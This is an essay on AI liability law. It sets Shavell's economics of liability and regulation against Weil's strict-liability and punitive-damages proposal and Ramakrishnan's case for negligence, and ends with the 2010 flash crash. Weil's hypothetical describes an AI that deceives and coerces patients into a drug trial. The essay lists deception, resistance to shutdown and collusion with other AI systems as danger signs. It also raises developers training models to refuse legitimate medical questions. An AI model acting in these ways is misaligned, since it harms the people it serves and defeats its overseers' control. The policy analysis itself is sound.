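# Liability after the fact as a substitute for predicting harms from interacting AI systems

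## How liability and regulation each prevent harm

The law can control a dangerous activity through *ex ante regulation*, which consists of rules, licences or tests that apply before any harm occurs, or through *ex post liability*, which is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. For example, a building code is ex ante regulation, while a lawsuit over a collapsed balcony imposes ex post liability. Although the lawsuit comes after the collapse, an owner who expects to have to pay has a reason to inspect the balcony beforehand. Economists who study accident law care mostly about this incentive.

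The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes two basic forms of liability by what a court has to find. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. Under *negligence*, he pays only if he took less than due care, the level of care the court requires. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

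Liability looks most attractive where government cannot predict what will go wrong, which may be true of interacting AI systems. If the users of these systems must pay for any harm the systems do and carry insurance against it, then they and their insurers have a financial reason to do the forecasting that a regulator cannot. The argument is weaker when many parties cause a loss together, as many trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market, when the party at fault is insolvent, a familiar problem with Texas oil and gas wells, or when no payment could repair the loss.

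### Why a regulator may not see the harm coming

Two AI systems interact when the output of one changes what the other does. An *interaction harm* is a harm that several systems cause by acting on one another and that none would have caused alone. An AI model's *developer* is the organisation that builds it, and a system's *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts it to use. The developer and deployer are often different, and the deployers of two interacting systems may not know of each other.

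In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI scheduler that overbooks slightly because some patients miss their appointments. Many patients use AI assistants that reserve two or three appointments each and cancel the spares at the last minute. The scheduler counts these cancellations as missed appointments and overbooks more heavily. The company behind the assistants then issues an update that stops them from reserving spares. The next morning, forty people arrive for twenty places, and a patient who needed treatment that day goes home without it. The scheduler would have worked well if patients had always booked only once, and if the clinic had never overbooked, the spare reservations would have been just a nuisance and the update an improvement.

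A regulator who tested the scheduler and the assistant separately would have passed both. Only the clinic knew its overbooking rate, only the assistant company knew the date of its update, and both facts mattered. Testing the two systems together would not have helped for long, since either could change the following week. The number of combinations is also very large. A hundred different systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and an update to any one system puts in doubt every test that included it.

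The regulator can still use rules that don't require a forecast, such as a cap on overbooking, which would have limited the damage whatever the assistants did. Deployers know more than the regulator about their own systems, but they may know little more about the interaction. The clinic knew its scheduler well but knew nothing about the update.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out the standard way to choose between liability and regulation. The choice depends on whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether an injurer could pay in full for the harm, whether the injurer might never be sued, and how much each system costs to administer.

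A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models the comparison mathematically. A party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises the total, *x + p(x)h*. Theamount of harm *h* differs between parties, and each party knows its own *h*, while the regulator knows only how *h* is distributed among them. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, and the best single standard is the level of care that suits a party with average *h*. Safer parties then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. A strictly liable party that is sure to be sued and able to pay faces the same total that society wants to minimise, calculated with its own *h*.

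Suppose a deployer's system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in harm, an expected loss of $100,000. Monitoring that costs $40,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5% and save $50,000 in expected damages. A strictly liable deployer would buy the monitoring because it lowers its expected annual costs from $100,000 to $90,000. No official would have to require the monitoring or even know that it exists.

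Negligence can lead to the same decision. If a court would treat the monitoring as due care, the deployer can spend $40,000 and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $100,000. But the court then has to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the deployer took, whereas under strict liability, as Shavell points out, it need only observe the harm. For interaction harms, a negligence court therefore faces much of the regulator's difficulty, although it has to study only one known accident instead of every accident that might happen.

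Insurance need not remove the incentive to monitor. An insurer that can see whether the deployer monitors its system will charge a fair premium of $50,000 if it does and $100,000 if it does not, so the deployer still gains by monitoring. If the insurer cannot see how careful its customers are, full cover would remove their reason to be careful. Insurers usually respond by offering partial cover, which leaves customers with some of the risk, but customers then still tend to take less care than is ideal. Whether insurers can do part of the forecasting therefore depends on what they can observe inside a deployer's business.

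Liability still depends on someone estimating the odds correctly. A deployer who wrongly believed that monitoring would cut the chance of harm only to 0.7% would expect to save $30,000 and would not buy it. In an extension of his model, Shavell supposes that the regulator knows something about the size of the harm that the parties do not. Regulation can then do better than liability if the danger is far greater than the parties estimate. Interacting AI systems could well fit this description in one respect, because an agency that collected accident reports from hundreds of deployers might notice a pattern that no single deployer could.

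Limited assets and the chance of escaping suit both weaken liability. In the same model, if *y* is the injurer's assets and *q* is the probability that a suit follows the harm, the injurer now minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. In the monitoring example, a 70% chance of suit shrinks the expected saving from $50,000 to $35,000, and assets of only $6 million shrink it to $30,000 even if suit is certain. Neither saving covers the cost of monitoring. Economists call an injurer with too few assets to pay *judgment-proof*. Courts can in principle correct for missing suits by dividing the damages by *q*, so that injurers who are sued also pay for harms that escape suit, but this does not help when the injurer has no more money to pay.

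In Shavell's account, victims do not sue when they cannot trace a harm to its source, when the harm takes many years to show, or when it is so widely spread that no single victim finds a suit worthwhile. At least two of these conditions can apply to interaction harms. The patient at the clinic sees a crowded waiting room but not the software behind it, and the other people who lost a morning would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over it.

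Shavell's numerical example shows how quickly the advantage can shift between liability and regulation. The harm a party might do is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives results for three combinations of a party's assets and chance of being sued, including the best standard when parties must both obey the regulator and pay for harm.

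| Assets | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When parties are most able to pay damages, the regulator can set a low standard, because the threat of damages leads all but the least dangerous of them to exceed it. When parties are least able to pay, liability prevents no harm beyond what the standard already prevents. Between these extremes, liability and regulation work better together than either does alone, and Shavell regards joint use as generally the best policy.

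Lawsuits are expensive to administer, and Shavell cites estimates that they consume a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But they happen only after harm occurs, while a regulator also has to check on people who never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that negligence therefore saves enforcement costs compared with regulation, and that courts can afford to examine conduct in more detail than inspectors do. It is less clear whether negligence or strict liability has lower administrative costs, since strict liability should bring more cases, but each should cost less because the parties don't have to argue over due care.

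Shavell thought that existing law roughly followed these factors. Liability governs a man who fells a tree onto his neighbour's garage, because he knows more about the tree than any agency could, the damage is modest, and it is clear who caused it. Regulation governs the pasteurisation of milk, where the right procedure is easy to establish, and environmental hazards, where the harm can exceed a firm's assets and is hard to trace. Interacting AI systems share features with both groups. Their deployers have private knowledge, which is a reason to use liability, but the harm is difficult to trace, which is a reason not to rely on it.

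### How careful, and how much

The discussion so far has covered only how carefully a deployer runs a system. The deployer also chooses whether to run it, how many copies to run, and how many tasks to give them. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two forms of liability affect this choice, the *level of activity*, differently.

His example is driving. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and the more they drive, the more accidents they cause. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so they consider only their enjoyment of a trip and will drive on a whim. Under strict liability, they pay for every pedestrian they injure, so they drive only when the trip is also worth the expected cost of accidents. Businesses pass this cost on to customers. Strictly liable taxi drivers add it to their fares, so people take fewer taxis.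 Under negligence, fares don't include it, so people take too many rides and there are too many accidents.

The monitoring example shows the same thing if we assume that running the system would earn the deployer $70,000 a year before these costs. Monitoring costs $40,000 and still leaves $50,000 of expected harm, so running the system would be a net loss to society of $20,000. Under negligence, the deployer pays for the monitoring but owes no damages, so it runs the system at a profit of $30,000. Under strict liability, it would bear the full $90,000, so it leaves the system off.

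Courts could in theory ask whether a defendant should have driven, or deployed, so much, but they mostly ask how carefully he did it because they rarely have the information to judge how much was reasonable. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that is hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. This matters for AI because harm from interacting systems may depend more on how many are running than on carelessness in any one of them, and because research into how they interact is one of the most useful precautions a firm could take.

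Strict liability has a corresponding weakness in that it does not restrain victims' activity. Pedestrians who are sure of full compensation if they cross the road carefully have no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. He concluded that strict liability is preferable when restraining injurers' activity is more important than restraining victims'. When AI systems interact, the victim may also be a deployer, and its own activity may make an accident more likely.

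### Using both

Governments often use liability and regulation together, as one might expect if each has gaps. In the United States, drug manufacturers must test a new medicine before they can sell it, and they remain liable for injuries it causes afterwards. Economists nevertheless tended to treat the two as substitutes and to recommend whichever was cheaper to run. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) argued in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that they can be complements, for a different reason than Shavell's. In their model, every injurer can pay and every victim sues, but a firm subject to negligence does not know in advance what standard of care a court will apply.

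Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in the working-paper version of the article, argue that extra care benefits a firm in two ways: it makes accidents less costly, and it makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent. When the legal standard is fairly predictable, the second benefit can be large enough to make firms spend too much on care. Suppose the monitoring cost $60,000 and prevented only $50,000 of harm, but lowered the chance of a negligence finding from 90% to 10%. The firm's expected costs would fall from $90,000 to $65,000, so it would buy the monitoring even though society would be better off without it. When the standard is very unpredictable, care makes little difference to the verdict and firms take too little of it. Suppose the monitoring cost the original $40,000, and a firm expected to lose in court 50% of the time without it and 30% of the time with it. The firm's expected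 costs would be $50,000 without monitoring and $55,000 with it, so it would skip the monitoring.

A minimum safety rule makes firms take more care, which helps where they would have taken too little and does damage where they were already taking too much. Where it helps, the rule should generally demand less than the ideal level of care, because the fear of a negligence verdict will lead firms to make up the difference. Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example where nobody could be sure what a court would require, and car accidents as one where the standard was well known. Interacting AI systems today look much more like genetic engineering did then. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later found that the argument needed one further, mild assumption to be complete.

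*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) starts from the concern that judicial mistakes deter firms from useful activity. It proposes that the regulator set a safety standard in advance and that, in some situations, firms that meet it be exempt from liability. Kolstad and colleagues would instead leave firms that meet the minimum standard open to lawsuits, because the threat of being sued also leads them to take care.

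Their argument applies only to negligence. Under strict liability, there is no standard of care for a court to get wrong or a firm to guess at, and a firm that can pay and is certain to be sued bears the full expected cost of its accidents. Adding safety rules to strict liability for AI therefore requires other justifications. Shavell's model includes three: some deployers cannot pay, some victims do not sue, and a regulator understands some dangers better than the deployers do.

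## Gabriel Weil's proposal: strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance for AI

When a firm cannot pay for the harm it might do, Shavell's usual answer is to regulate it. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, looked for a solution within liability law in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He was concerned with AI systems that could kill a million people or cause human extinction, disasters after which nobody could collect damages. He therefore proposed that AI companies pay punitive damages for that risk when one of their systems causes a smaller harm that a court can still deal with. He combined this with strict liability, a broad view of which harms are foreseeable, and compulsory insurance.

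Weil's starting point is that a company that deploys a dangerous system keeps the profits while strangers bear much of the risk. The textbook remedy is a tax, and he supports one for carbon emissions. In an interview for the AI podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explained why he would treat AI differently. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so emissions are easy to tax, but a flood victim cannot trace the flood to one driver. AI is harder to tax because two systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but a victim can often tell which system did the harm. It is doubtful that victims could do so when the harm comes from systems interacting, as with the overbooking at the clinic.

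The proposal leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Weil thinks even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems, and he does not expect Congress to know better. A company that expects to pay for its system's mistakes might test it longer, or wait six months for better tools to examine it.

### Who would be strictly liable

Weil argues that victims would often lose under existing American law. To prove negligence, they have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe. He thinks courts would not accept "don't build it" as such a precaution, just as they do not ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk. Under product liability, the law on defective goods, a victim who blames a product's design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which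 Weil regards as much the same test as negligence. Product liability also covers only commercial sellers, so it would not apply to a company that built a system for its own use.

Weil would rather have courts treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems, those with unpredictable abilities and goals their makers cannot control, as an *abnormally dangerous activity*. This category covers uncommon activities, such as using explosives, that carry a serious and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for general readers, Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A clinic's appointment scheduler would almost certainly not qualify, so negligence would still govern many of the ordinary systems that can do harm by interacting.

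One company may train a general model, another may adapt it to a particular task, and a third may sell the result. Weil would have the court decide which of them engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity. Those companies would be strictly liable, and the victim would have to prove negligence against the others. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim could collect the whole loss from any one of the liable companies, which could then recover shares from the rest. A developer would therefore have a reason to ask what its customers were doing with its model.

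A company is normally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. This limit is part of the doctrine of *proximate cause*, which excludes injuries too remotely connected with what the defendant did. Weil asks courts to interpret foreseeability broadly in AI cases. Under a narrow interpretation, a company could avoid liability by showing that nobody had imagined the particular way its system failed, so it would benefit from not looking for possible failures. A broad interpretation gives it a reason to search for failures that nobody has yet described. This is especially useful for harms from interacting AI systems, because the exact way these harms unfold is usually unexpected.

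Even under a broad interpretation, liability may not reach every company that contributes to a harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that hurts someone. He thinks it implausible that Meta could be liable, and suggests that direct regulation of published models may be necessary. The harm in this example arises from companies reacting to one another, much as other harms arise from AI systems reacting to one another.

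### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Strict liability would make companies pay for harms when they can afford the compensation. It does little about an *uninsurable risk*, a risk of loss too large for any insurer or defendant to cover. Weil's remedy is *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter. If a system did moderate harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more, the company would also pay for the risk of that greater harm.

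The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell had already argued that punitive damages should make up for harms that escape suit, which is the correction that divides damages by the probability of suit. Weil extends it to harms that have not occurred. His post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, *S*, that one victim would receive:

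*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the company's conduct, the sum of each possible catastrophe's size multiplied by its probability. *CP* is the victim's own loss and *CT* is the total payable harm that the conduct was expected to cause, so *CP/CT* is the victim's share. *EP* measures how much precautions against this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, *EP* is 1, and if they reduce it by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all payable harms. A victim deceived by the system would probably receive more than one hurt by an ordinary software fault, because preventing deception should do more to prevent a catastrophe.

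Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough patients honestly, the system deceives and coerces people into joining, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the 100 would then receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their actual loss.

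These figures give the company the right incentive only if the accident was certain to happen. The formula defines *CT* as expected harm, but Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, which is a different amount if the accident might not have happened. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion for the company to expect to pay the full $2 billion.

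Current law makes either award hard to obtain. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his paper, adds that there is no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. He thinks state courts can change these rules but probably won't. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the change would affect all of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and might be unconstitutional.

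A legislature could act more easily than a court. It could drop the malice requirement and send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. It could also announce the rules before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

### Insurance as a condition of deployment

Weil would also require companies to insure advanced systems before training or deploying them. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. The company could go ahead if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or, in a later version of the proposal, if its investors put up enough money for it to insure itself.

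The main reason to make insurance compulsory is that some companies underestimate the danger. The threat of damages has little effect on an executive who thinks an accident is impossible, but an insurer charges according to its own estimate of the risk, and the premium is due before anything goes wrong. Insurance cannot replace liability, however, because a company that would owe nothing after an accident has nothing to insure. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to advisers to California who had suggested that insurance alone might make companies bear their costs.

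The insurance requirement also brings back part of the forecasting that liability was supposed to spare the regulator. An official still has to decide how much harm a system could do, although not how the company should prevent it. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation. Insurers may be more cautious than developers, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

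Insurers also cannot sell unlimited cover. Weil understood in 2024 that the largest policies available covered about $10 billion, roughly enough to pay for a thousand deaths at the value American regulators place on a life. His paper had set the limit of insurability at $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover. Ordinary damages would cover risks below the limit, and punitive damages would cover those above it.

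The main parts of the proposal have stayed the same since 2024, but insurance has become more prominent. The original paper's abstract lists insurance among further changes that would need legislation. Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), gives it equal place with strict liability and punitive damages. The paper, now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, will appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. Strict liability for AI catastrophes also appears in draft legislation, including a model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

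### A $1 billion risk and a $100 billion award

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that the company could pay for. Punitive damages after that accident would have to be $100 billion for the company to expect to pay $1 billion in them.

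Few companies could pay this. If the company had $10 billion in assets and insurance, it would expect to pay at most 1% of that, or $100 million, for a risk ten times as large. Weil proposed punitive damages because companies couldn't pay for the harm from a catastrophe, but the punitive damages can also be more than a company can pay.

The limit on assets also undermines one of the formula's advantages, which is that a company can't reduce its expected punitive damages by preventing only the small accidents. Suppose the company made the small accident ten times less likely without making the catastrophe any less likely. The formula would raise the award to $1 trillion, so a company that could pay it would still have expected damages of $1 billion. But the company with $10 billion would have its expected payment fall from $100 million to $10 million. It would gain by preventing an accident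 that warns of the catastrophe, while the catastrophe stayed just as likely. Weil recognises the risk that companies will prevent only the small accidents, and wants juries to give great weight to how closely those accidents are related to the catastrophe. But changing the weight doesn't help once the award exceeds the company's assets.

Awards become affordable when small accidents are common. If the company expected ten related accidents, the award for each would need to be only $100 million. The method therefore suits dangers that often cause smaller accidents first, and fails when there are no such accidents. Weil accepts this limit, though he points out that companies need only expect a warning accident to be likely, and that one may be enough. He would want other policies for catastrophes that are likely to arrive without warning.

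A formal model by Chen et al. supports part of Weil's case. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary AI accidents can increase social welfare, partly by discouraging them from giving AI products too much autonomy. But when companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the ideal result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

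### Whether a jury can estimate a catastrophe

Liability spares officials from predicting the accident, but Weil's punitive damages require a court to estimate how likely a much larger accident was, even though it never happened. In the example above, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would award $1 trillion.

Weil would give juries the results of technical tests. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that it was capable of doing so, and another the probability that it would do so if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the size of the loss, then adding up the results for every type of catastrophe, would give a minimum for *N*. Experts could also look for warning signs such as deceptiveness, resistance to being shut down, or a tendency to collude with other AI systems. The jury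 would have to ignore hindsight and ask what a reasonable person with the company's information would have estimated at the time of training or deployment.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball traces the growth of American liability law since the late nineteenth century. He thinks that judges and juries are poorly suited to such technical decisions and that liability should not be a tool for remaking how companies behave. Contracts can settle who pays when a developer's product hurts a customer, but they cannot protect people who never signed one, and Weil worries most about those people.

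The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed restricting juries' discretion with a fixed formula, under which punitive damages would rise with the number of listed danger signs present in an AI accident. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts it would remove much discretion, since many of the signs are matters of degree. He would welcome a simpler formula than his own if someone could show that it tracked the risk.

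Weil's main reply is that regulators have to estimate the danger too. They must decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen a particular system fail. This is a good answer to anyone who would replace the jury with a regulator. Weil also claims that regulation requires more knowledge than liability does, because regulators must know which precautions work. But his own formula requires some of this knowledge, since *EP* and *EA* depend on how much a precaution against one harm would reduce another.

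Weil also argues that large mistakes by juries are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. This holds only if the company can pay the full award. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion and the company has exactly that much. If juries were equally likely to award $5 billion or $195 billion, the average award would be correct, but the company would pay only $52.5 billion on average, because it could pay only $100 billion of the larger award.

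*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* gives similar reasons for doubting that such awards would make companies more careful. It argues instead for a scheme in which the state insures the largest risks and charges companies according to the danger they pose.

### The case for negligence

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung started the exchange that led Weil to call liability the ideal centrepiece of AI policy. Their *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) treated it only as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, also wrote a RAND guide to existing law, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. His longest criticism of strict liability, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers.

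Ramakrishnan's central objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they receive only part of the benefit. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train its model to refuse such questions, and many people with good reasons to ask would lose a useful answer. Weil replies that government should reward the benefits separately, through grants or tax credits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the model's behaviour, because the developer could keep the subsidy and still avoid liability by having the model refuse. Ramakrishnan has the better argument for everyday uses such as questions about medicine, but his argument is weaker for a model that can design a new pathogen, where a refusal deprives the public of much less.

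Strict liability could be limited to such dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could distinguish them from other abilities. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. That would shield many developers from strict liability but leave deployers subject to it. The rule also excludes activities in common use, so it may become harder to apply as powerful models spread. A legislature could override these limits.

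Ramakrishnan illustrates his objection about insolvency with a numerical example. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures and include the cost of the programme and the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
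|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, if a court accepted the advanced programme as due care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and avoid the $60 million cost of the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would encourage both the advanced and comprehensive programmes. On his figures, however, the incentive is too weak for the comprehensive one, because if a court required it, the developer would do better to spend $10 million on the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

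In this example, strict liability with compulsory insurance would achieve about as much as negligence. If insurance raised the amount that victims could collect to $10 billion, and the premium reflected the developer's precautions, the advanced programme would cost the developer a total of $100 million and the basic one $110 million. Neither rule would lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme.

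Weil returned to the weaknesses of negligence in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. He argues that when a model fails in a way that current science could neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be the careless act. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and the developers all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions.

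When a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction alone. This would spare victims much of the work of proving fault. The inference would not help the patient at the clinic, because the scheduler and the assistants each did what their makers intended.

Of Ramakrishnan's objections, the most troubling for leaving prediction to private parties is that liability can discourage them from predicting. A company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence that a victim's lawyer can use, so it may prefer not to run the test or publish the result. Strict liability alone reduces this problem, since the company pays for an accident whatever it knew. Weil's punitive damages bring the problem back, because they depend on what a reasonable company would have concluded from the information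 it had or should have had. An alarming test result would raise the award, but a court could seldom tell what a test that nobody ran would have found.

Ramakrishnan concludes that government agencies or neutral experts must have the power to check that developers are investigating the risks. Weil does not object to regulation alongside liability, as long as the law creating the regulation still lets victims sue.

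## The 2010 flash crash: a loss caused by many trading programs at once

Weil's proposal works best when a victim can tell which system caused the harm. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5 or 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many firms were trading through automated programs at the time. Regulators first traced the fall to one large sale, and five years later they accused a different trader of contributing to it. The most important program involved followed a simple fixed rule, so its part in the crash should have been easier to reconstruct than that of a modern AI system.

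### What happened on 6 May

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary of their report. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones average of large companies was down about 2.5%. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was then worth a little over $50,000. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price more than usual.

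At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The seller used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. Within the previous year, it had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

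Many of the first contracts probably went to high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly but seldom hold more than a few thousand contracts. These traders built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. With few other buyers, they began trading the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

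All this trading raised the volume, and the mutual fund company's program sold faster when volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program's target would be to sell about 900 a minute. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by trading with one another, the target would rise to about 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived.

The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The mutual fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, as prices rose rapidly.

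Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell them had programs that paused when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for problems. Some of these firms then offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Some orders could be filled only at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices far from the market price that dealers post because they are required to quote a price at all times. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. According to SEC testimony, Procter & Gamble fell by about 37% at one point, and the Dow, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

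### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on the high-frequency traders in *The Flash Crash*. They used confidential records of E-mini transactions from 3 to 6 May to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behaviour and counted as intermediaries those that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any one time. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

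In second-by-second data on holdings and prices, high-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, and this pattern did not change significantly as the market collapsed. The most they held together was about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May as on the other days, which was far too little to absorb a sale of 75,000. The less active intermediaries did change their behaviour, and some stopped trading.

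These findings make it hard to call the high-frequency traders careless. They traded much as they always did, and nobody in the E-mini market had a formal obligation to keep buying. But ordinary trading can still make a crash worse. An earlier version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had worsened it by how they responded to the selling. The published version draws no causal conclusion from how holdings and prices moved together, because each affects the other. Even with a record of every trade, economists could not say how much of the fall these 16 accounts had caused.

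### The case against Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from London. In 2015, American authorities charged him with offences including *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, usually to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had contributed to the market conditions that led to the flash crash. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Greenberg Traurig, 2016).

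He also settled the CFTC's civil case, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) gives the details. From 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time on the day of the crash, Sarao kept five or six large sell orders slightly above the market price. They were worth between $170 million and a little over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders on display. His program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times to keep other traders from accepting them. He cancelled these orders a minute before the steepest part of the fall, but he placed and cancelled other false orders until 2:45.

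Sarao admitted that his actions "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance", meaning far more orders to sell than to buy. The order cites the regulators' preliminary finding that such an imbalance helped drive buyers away and so contributed to the crash. The order does not find that the crash would have been avoided without him, or estimate his share of the fall.

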